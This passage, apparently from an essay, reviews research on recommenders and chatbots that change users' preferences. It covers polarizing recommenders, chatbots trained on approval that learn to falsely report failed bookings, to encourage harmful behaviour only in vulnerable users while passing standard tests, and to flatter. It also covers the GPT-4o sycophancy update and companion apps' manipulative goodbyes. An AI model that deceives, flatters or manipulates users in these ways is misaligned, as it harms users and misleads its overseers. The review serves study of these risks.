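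They also simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. In each of 20 trials, 20 small neural networks learned to predict clicks and competed every ten steps. With competition, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and at low accuracy competition led to less change than ordinary training did. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how real users change. It shows that a company can't rule out long-run influence on users just by making each version of its software pursue only immediate results.

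Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system that directly scores long-run results. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations did not affect later preferences. This is the comparison used for Leo above.

Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the other side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

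With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to infer their politics. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now wanted more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't do this with centrists because nothing it showed them changed their tastes. Showing right-wing articles to left-wing users is the clearest sign of tampering, since a recommender has no short-term reason to keep showing people articles they ignore.

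The program used the same strategy on four types of user that were not in its training. A much cruder policy, which made the first third of its recommendations at random and then always chose the source with the best record, earned similar rewards. The program could therefore have done about as well without polarizing anyone, but it learned to polarize users each time the researchers retrained it.

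*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who behave more like the fox. At each step they move towards tastes that would make them more satisfied with what they expect to see, while giving some weight to their present tastes. The model does not specify whether they do this knowingly, so it could describe either adaptation or character planning. The recommender can take advantage of this tendency by controlling what users expect, as the second kiln owner took advantage of the women's frustration by closing the training.

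The researchers made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes. A system trained on long-run engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, and a short-sighted one scored 5.71. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-run system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. The long-run system had kept users engaged with things they would not have wanted at the start.

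They then trained a long-run system to satisfy users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, all weighted equally. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The three measures added up to 16.05 for this system, 9.69 for the short-sighted one and 6.33 for the original long-run one.

The researchers trained the new system to raise this sum, so its high total shows that the method can work, but not that the sum measures what is good for people. In a harder test, the system trained on a model of the simulated users, built from 7,500 records of their past choices, instead of on the users themselves. It still scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. Real people may have more complicated tastes than these simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose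 a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system.

### What experiments on real feeds have found

Field experiments can test whether ranking changes real people, though most have measured political attitudes rather than tastes like Leo's. A group of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta, found no effect on polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that those experiments tested changes including chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources.

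For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points cooler. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said that participants basically could not notice the reranking.

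Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment on more platforms. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' usual rankings and the rest were each given one of five alternatives. One of these moved constructive posts up, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

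On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Nationally, that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a less divisive feed need not reduce the time users spend on a platform. The researchers could change only desktop feeds, and they expect larger effects if a platform made the same changes for everyone.

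Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to Leo, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on polarization or party loyalty.

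Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. Among the former chronological users whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not.

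As with Leo, exposure changed what people later chose to see, although the effects were small. X's algorithm may promote what people click on today, and the lasting change may be a side effect. The experiment does not show that the algorithm promotes activists because following them makes people easier to engage. Some users may also have discovered accounts they would have liked all along, which is closer to learning than to manipulation.

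There is some evidence that a recommender's objective matters. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment, not on a live platform, in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. To find out whether a real system exploits changes in taste, a platform could train one version to maximize each day's clicks and another to maximize clicks over several months, assign users to them at random, and later show both groups the same test posts. If the two groups responded differently, the platform would know that rewarding long-run clicks had changed what people wanted.

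### Charging the system for changing Leo

The simplest fix is to penalize the recommender for changing Leo's tastes. His probability of clicking on outrage rises by 0.4, so if the company subtracts this change multiplied by a weight *w*, showing him outrage twice scores 1.2 − 0.4*w*. Varied news still scores 1.0, so outrage loses once *w* exceeds 0.5. However, the company has to account for later recommendations when it sets the weight. Over ten recommendations, outrage leads by 2.6 clicks, so a one-time penalty for the change is enough only if *w* exceeds 6.5.

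The penalty would also block chess lessons if Leo clicked on them with the same probabilities as outrage, 0.4 at first and 0.8 after one exposure. Leo would be delighted to find that he enjoys chess, but the penalty depends only on the size of the change.

The company could instead penalize only changes that would not have happened anyway. Suppose an election is approaching, and Leo's probability of clicking on outrage would rise to 0.6 by the second step on its own. Starting with outrage would raise it by only another 0.2, so showing outrage twice earns 1.2 − 0.2*w*. Showing varied news first and outrage second earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, with no penalty. When *w* exceeds 0.5, the second option earns more, so the system shows outrage only after Leo's taste has shifted on its own.

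Somebody still has to decide how users' tastes would have changed without the recommender. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* asks whether the right comparison is a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The choice matters because people may also become more partisan when left to themselves. The experiment on X raises a practical problem. If switching off an algorithm does not undo its effects, a company cannot switch it off for a few weeks to find out how its long-standing users would have developed without it.

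### Leaving Leo's taste out of the score

Another approach ignores the change in tastes instead of penalizing it. The company scores every recommendation as if Leo's probability of clicking on outrage were still 0.4. Showing him outrage twice then scores 0.8, which is less than varied news scores. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe two proposals of this kind. Everitt and colleagues would base recommendations on the preferences the user would have had without the system. Farquhar and colleagues would prevent the system from using changes in the user's preferences as a means to its goal.

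Neither proposal keeps Leo's tastes fixed. If he clicked on varied news with a probability of only 0.3, a system that ignored the change in his tastes would still show him outrage, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and he would still acquire the taste for it. But the system would not be steering him towards that taste, and if the company offered him something better, outrage's effect on him would not count in its favour. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, since good arguments and evidence also change what people want.

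The incentive is hard to hide in practice. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating competing learners among different environments, so that a learner that changed its users would be moved before it could benefit. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the simulated news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered using fixes designed for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the formula that scores it. Most of those fixes assume that the hidden thing the system should leave alone does not affect what it observes next. That assumption fails for a recommender, which learns from clicks that depend on the tastes it should leave alone. A company could instead score recommendations against a fixed model of each user's tastes, but then someone who became interested in politics on their own might wait a long time to see political content.

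*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that shortening the system's planning horizon is not a general solution either. A shorter horizon can make slow influence impossible or leave the system with no net gain from it. If Leo needed ten exposures to acquire his taste for outrage, the system would lose 0.1 clicks on each and gain 0.3 on each later recommendation, so the change would increase total clicks only from the fourteenth recommendation onward. A system that plans five steps ahead would therefore not change his taste.

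But a system with a short horizon can also miss later losses. Suppose Leo clicks on a misleading headline with probability 0.7, which annoys him so much that his probability of clicking on anything next time falls to 0.2. A system that scores one step at a time chooses the headline. One that scores both steps does not, because the headline yields 0.9 expected clicks in total, compared with 1.0 for the alternative. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

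### Which Leo should decide?

These repairs differ in whether a recommendation is judged by Leo's old wants, his new ones or the ones he might have had. Carroll and colleagues study this problem in general in the 2024 paper. A standard model of a decision problem uses one fixed reward function to score what the system does. They instead use a different reward function for each state of mind a person might be in, and they let the system's actions change that state. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could end up with.

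Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially wants never to see them, even if he later comes to believe them, but once converted he always wants to see them. If each step is scored by Bob's wants at the time, the system maximizes the sum of *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *R* is the reward, θₜ is Bob's state of mind at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the system's state and *a*ₜ is its action. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 by his original wants and each later one scores +100 by his new wants, so if there are at least three steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

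The paper proves a more general result for cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, changing the person is the best policy by this measure when the horizon is long enough. Leo's case meets this condition because outrage eventually earns 0.8 clicks per recommendation, while varied news never earns more than 0.5.

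The paper compares eight objectives and finds a problem with each.

| Whose wants score the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The system can gain by making those wants easier to satisfy |
| The person's wants at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more freedom to influence |
| The person's wants at the start | The system can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
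| The wants the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on those wants, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's wants at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's wants at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system may choose clickbait, and is less capable |
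| One set of wants that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
| Every set of wants the person could come to have | The only acceptable option may be to do nothing |

Judging by people's original wants can turn out badly, even though it may seem the safest choice. The paper shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry does not make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and hate it, but an assistant that counts only his original wants will keep him writing poems indefinitely.

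The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows the system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants they might come to have. For Bob, this rules out the conspiracy theories, because they are worse than doing nothing by his original wants. But if clicks measure Leo's wants and the alternative is varied news, it also rules out the chess lessons, because two lessons are worth 0.8 by his original wants and two pieces of varied news are worth 1.0.

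Carroll and colleagues point out that influence that seems sinister in such an example may seem welcome if we change the story but keep the mathematics the same. Outrage and chess have the same effect on Leo's clicks, so no rule based only on his clicks can permit one and forbid the other.

### Asking people what they want to want

Leo could tell the site which of the two changes he would welcome. Ashton and Franklin argue that penalties and causal methods will fail unless they account for such meta-preferences. One of the two researchers, for instance, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. If Leo says he would be glad to enjoy chess but not outrage, the company can remove the penalty from chess and keep it on outrage. With a weight of 1, chess then earns 1.2, varied news 1.0 and outrage 0.8.

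People also care how their wants change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these views preference-change preferences. Leo may want to enjoy chess but object if the site gets him interested by making him worry that he is stupid. Franklin and colleagues draw on Colburn's account of autonomy to class learning and character planning as acceptable ways to change preferences, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable.

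Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change someone's preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid it. A site could ask before recommending a course of chess lessons, but it could hardly ask before every post, and it would first have to know how each post affects people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes an easier approach, in which Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, take account of their answers, and later ask whether they approve of any changes in themselves. It also notes a conflict of interest, since some people want to spend less time on Facebook than Meta wants them to.

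A system could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones, as Ashton and Franklin admit. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but the obedient wife's upbringing shaped hers. Including Leo's approval in the score could make the problem worse, because the system could then increase its reward by changing his meta-preferences. If it made him proud of his anger, it would earn both clicks and approval.

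It would be safer to use Leo's answers as limits on what the system may do, as *Constructive Alignment* proposes, and never to reward the system for changing them. The company should also ask him before he starts using the feed, for the same reason that Beth's earlier views are better evidence about her welfare than the ones the dean gave her. Leo must still be free to change his answers, since he may come to dislike chess. If he asks for more outrage after six months on the site, the company could give him a few weeks of varied news and then ask him again.

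## Chatbots rewarded for approval and for keeping people talking

A recommender can only choose which posts Leo sees, but a chatbot writes its own replies and can adapt them to whatever he tells it. Its developers can also train it on whether people approve of those replies.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers train a chatbot. They start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score can combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. People can't rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings.

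Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a café. The chatbot could tell her frankly that her savings would last four months, or flatter her by praising her courage. The frank reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and has a 0.4 chance of a thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and has a 0.9 chance. If the developers give the thumbs-up a weight of *w*, the expected totals are 0.8 + 0.4*w* for the frank reply and 0.5 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.6, even though nobody asked for flattery.

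Flattery could change Nadia's beliefs, her behaviour or her wants. She might come to believe that the café would make money, hand in her notice, or come to prefer running a café to a secure income, even if she knows the odds. These changes can happen separately. For example, she might resign because she overestimates the profits, without wanting anything new. Most studies of chatbots have measured beliefs and behaviour, which are easier to observe than wants.

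Meta has tried this kind of training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 per cent higher.

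In a live test, a version of the chatbot with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them than the ordinary version, and a version with a larger weight received 28 per cent more. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by about 4 per cent in the first version and 16 per cent in the second. People's behaviour changed, but perhaps only because the cheerful replies suited wants they already had.

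The training also made the chatbot say goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the version with the larger weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. Training a chatbot to win approval can therefore conflict with the aim of keeping people talking.

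### Training on users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies with good ratings and away from replies with bad ones. They used four settings:

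- In therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the model learned to report a successful booking or to steer the user away from booking.
- In conversations about a risky decision, such as whether to try smoking, the model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.
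- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with users however extreme their views were.

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. A false report of a booking changes what a user believes, while the advice about smoking changed what simulated users did. The users in the therapy conversations already wanted the drugs, so the model encouraged an existing want.

The booking conversations come closest to the fable. A traveller wants a flight that she cannot book because the tool is broken, and the chatbot gives her a reason to stop wanting it. In one of the researchers' examples, it asks whether she is sure about going to New York in such weather. If she drops the idea, she has lost interest in something out of reach, as the fox did, although he came up with his own reason and hers came from the chatbot. But she does not know that the flight is out of reach,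 so hers is not an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

The question about the weather probably meets the explanatory condition, because the model learned to steer people away from bookings when this earned better ratings than admitting the failure. The influence may also be covert in Colburn's strict sense. If the traveller knew that the chatbot had raised the weather only because its tool was broken, she might well want the trip again.

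In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced this to 2 per cent of users, whom they described to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exact description did not matter, as long as something in the conversation distinguished the two groups.

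A company could easily miss this. The model trained with 2 per cent of such users scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because nearly all users would be getting good advice and the rest would be pleased with bad advice.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. These improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. The second used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the filter caught lies more easily than attempts to change what users wanted, so the model stopped falsely reporting success and instead talked users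 out of their trips.

When Williams and colleagues asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for users, and sometimes described deceiving them for their own benefit. As the researchers acknowledge, this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it cannot settle whether the model was aiming at anything, even though it looks like evidence of intent.

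The simulated users had no wants of their own, and the researchers call the setting with risky decisions unrealistic. Their experiments show what behavior this kind of training can produce if some users reward it, but not how often real users do so.

### What people say to chatbots, and what changes

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They used language models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and for ones in which a user handed moral judgements to Claude, or handed it personal decisions or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases Claude usually confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that the government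 was watching him, and seldom invented facts.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then complained that it did not sound like them. The researchers found no case in which someone's value judgements had clearly changed. Value judgements are the category closest to wants, but the method could detect a change only if the person recognised it in the same conversation, so it would also have missed the obedient wife.

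In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with a moderate or severe potential for harm and to those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, often because they regretted it. Ratings are therefore better at revealing regret than false beliefs. They may be even worse at revealing changed wants, because a person whose wants have changed will judge the chatbot by the new ones.

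Training on approval does not necessarily make this tendency worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 prompts designed to invite bad ones. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of bad replies. The other signals in the reward seem to have offset some of the pull towards pleasing people, but not enough to reverse it.

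Unlike conversation records, experiments can show what a chatbot changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro that researchers at Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and chose whether to commit themselves, including with money.

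The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer who only counts guilt trips in a transcript may misjudge their effect. The measure of success also includes honest persuasion. Someone who puts money into a recommended fund may still want more money, just as she did before, and have changed only her beliefs about how to get it.

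These experiments show what a model can do for someone who has given it a hidden goal. Training on approval raises a different problem, because harmful influence can appear even when the developers' stated goal is only to please people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

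The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the terms of Nadia's example, the developers had in effect made *w* too large. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

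OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before a release checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

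Nobody seems to have intended ChatGPT to encourage people's worst impulses. The company says this itself and has an interest in calling the episode a mistake, but it withdrew the update within days, which supports its claim. The episode was therefore probably not manipulation on Noggle's or Baron's account. The explanatory condition points more toward manipulation, since flattering replies probably became more common partly because people rewarded them.

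Whatever we call it, OpenAI was responsible for the release. Its staff chose to reward approval and then treated approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A model that pleases people too much will pass that test. Graff's comparison with negligence fits because the risk was known and the company could have tested for it, and a company that makes the same mistake now has less excuse.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if Nadia regretted her café a year later and gave the chatbot a bad rating. But as Leo's case showed, scoring a system over a longer period can also reward it for making users easier to satisfy. OpenAI would need to know whether Nadia was satisfied because the advice had been good or because the chatbot had lowered her standards.

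### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases that depend on people staying. Users often announce that they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11 and 24 per cent included a goodbye.

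The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5 per cent and Replika at 31 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics.

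The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a single farewell from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 whether they would consider leaving the app and whether the company should be liable.

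| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would leave the app | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 58 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 64 |
| Acting as if to hold the user back | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 61 |
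| Suggesting it is too soon to go | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 66 |
| Claiming that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 76 |

The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, was rare on the apps, and the researchers did not test it.

All five tactics kept people talking longer, but usually without making them want to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative farewell, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. Some wrote back because they were annoyed, and many were just being polite. Klenk suggests a reason for the politeness in his survey of generative AI, where he argues that chatbots invite people to treat their output as if a person had produced it, even when they know that no person did. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

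The hint works differently because it creates a new want. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say "one more thing", people became curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by more than 15 points out of 100 but did not raise enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The change in wants is very small and probably ends when the person hears the one more thing, but an app can repeat the hint at every goodbye.

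Most of these tactics are as open as Mike's attempt to make Janice feel guilty. People rated all five as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but the tactics still worked. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, warns that designers who define manipulation as hidden influence will look for different things from designers who define it as social pressure. A designer who looked only for hidden influence could approve most of these replies.

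The hint, a less obvious tactic, kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to consider leaving the app or to hold the company liable. Replies in which the chatbot held people back or claimed to be hurt provoked the strongest reactions. Companies that dropped only the tactics users complained about would keep the most effective one.

The apps' incentive is clear, but the study does not establish that anyone intended these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or an unplanned effect of training. On Character.ai, users also create many of the characters, and a clingy character might be imitating clingy people in fiction. To apply the explanatory condition, an investigator would need to know whether a company had rewarded longer sessions in training, or had seen that such replies kept people talking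 and left them in place. Flourish does show that a companion app can work without such replies.

Users' ratings of liability don't establish legal liability, and the participants were judging one message from an app they had never used. But now that the study is published, companies can no longer claim they don't know that such farewells occur and work, and a developer can test for them in an afternoon. Banning the six tactics would be a reasonable first step, but a chatbot that is still rewarded for every extra minute of conversation may learn others.

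### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A farewell can delay someone by a minute or two, but finding out whether a chatbot can create a lasting want requires following people for longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

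The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user. They could add this pattern to make the model warmer or subtract it to make it more distant. They randomly assigned participants to one of five settings and to either personal or political conversations.

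Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately because one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps playing a game he no longer enjoys. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, and by asking at the beginning and end of the month how much they intended to seek companionship from AI in future.

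At first, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the warm chatbots and grew used to the distant ones. Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, but faster with the warmer chatbots. Users of the warmer chatbots also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a different group of 1,506 people, a single conversation made no significant difference to their intentions a month later. Four weeks with a warmer chatbot did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

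The headline result needs some care, because people still liked the warm chatbots slightly more than the distant ones at the end of the month. They were not returning to something they had come to dislike. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which would take some extra time. Overall, 44 per cent did, but people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so than people with distant ones.

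For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting grew while liking fell, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some people with distant chatbots showed it too, but the researchers estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a distant one. They estimate one extra person for every 11 when comparing personal conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a distant one.

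The trial provides evidence of a changed want. An intention to seek AI companionship is close to a disposition to choose it, and because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference in warmth is the likely cause. Sadness at parting is weaker evidence, since people can be sad to leave a place they don't intend to revisit. Participants' choices months later would be stronger evidence than their intentions.

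The chatbots may have caused part of the change by altering people's beliefs. People who used the warm chatbots saw them more as friends and less as tools, by 14 points, and became 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. Someone may want a chatbot's company because she now thinks it enjoys hers. If she learned that a software setting produced its apparent affection, she might want its company less, though others might still miss the conversations.

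The trial shows that a chatbot's warmth can create a demand for more of it, but not that commercial chatbots are warm for that reason. The researchers set the warmth themselves to study its effects, and they did not reward the chatbot for making people come back. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking over that period. Developers may have made them so because people rate warm replies higher in short conversations, in which case the later demand is a side effect. If a company kept the warmth because it brought people back, the demand would help explain why the chatbot is warm, and "manipulation" would be a better description.

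If the demand is a side effect, a company could collect ratings after a month of use, when the appeal of extra warmth has mostly worn off. But if the company profits from the demand, later ratings would come from people whose wants it had already shaped, so it would be safer to ask people at the start how attached they would like to become, as with Leo.

For some people, the want may begin as adaptation. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated Claude as a romantic partner, some of whom said they could not find anyone in real life. Someone who turns to a chatbot because human company seems out of reach, and then stops wanting human company, has an adaptive preference much like the fox's. If a companion app deepens that preference because lonely people keep paying, it is also manipulating her, as the second kiln owner manipulated his workers. Meeting more people might help her, but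 it would not stop the app from asking her to stay whenever she left to see them.

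## The social media addiction trials of 2026

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard from a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube when she was six. She appears in court records as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. She was suing Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

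Kaley said that as a child she was on social media "all day long". According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she testified that she would run to the bathroom at school to check the likes on her posts, and that she could hardly concentrate because all she wanted was to stay on her feeds. She withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distorted and distressing view of one's own appearance. Reports differ on whether she joined Instagram at 9 or 11, but both ages are below Meta's minimum of 13.

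### What the companies wanted and what they knew

Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The jurors therefore had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. Her lawyers focused on how the companies had built their products, especially the endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters. An endless feed needs recommendation software to fill it, but news reports of the trial cover that software less than these simpler features.

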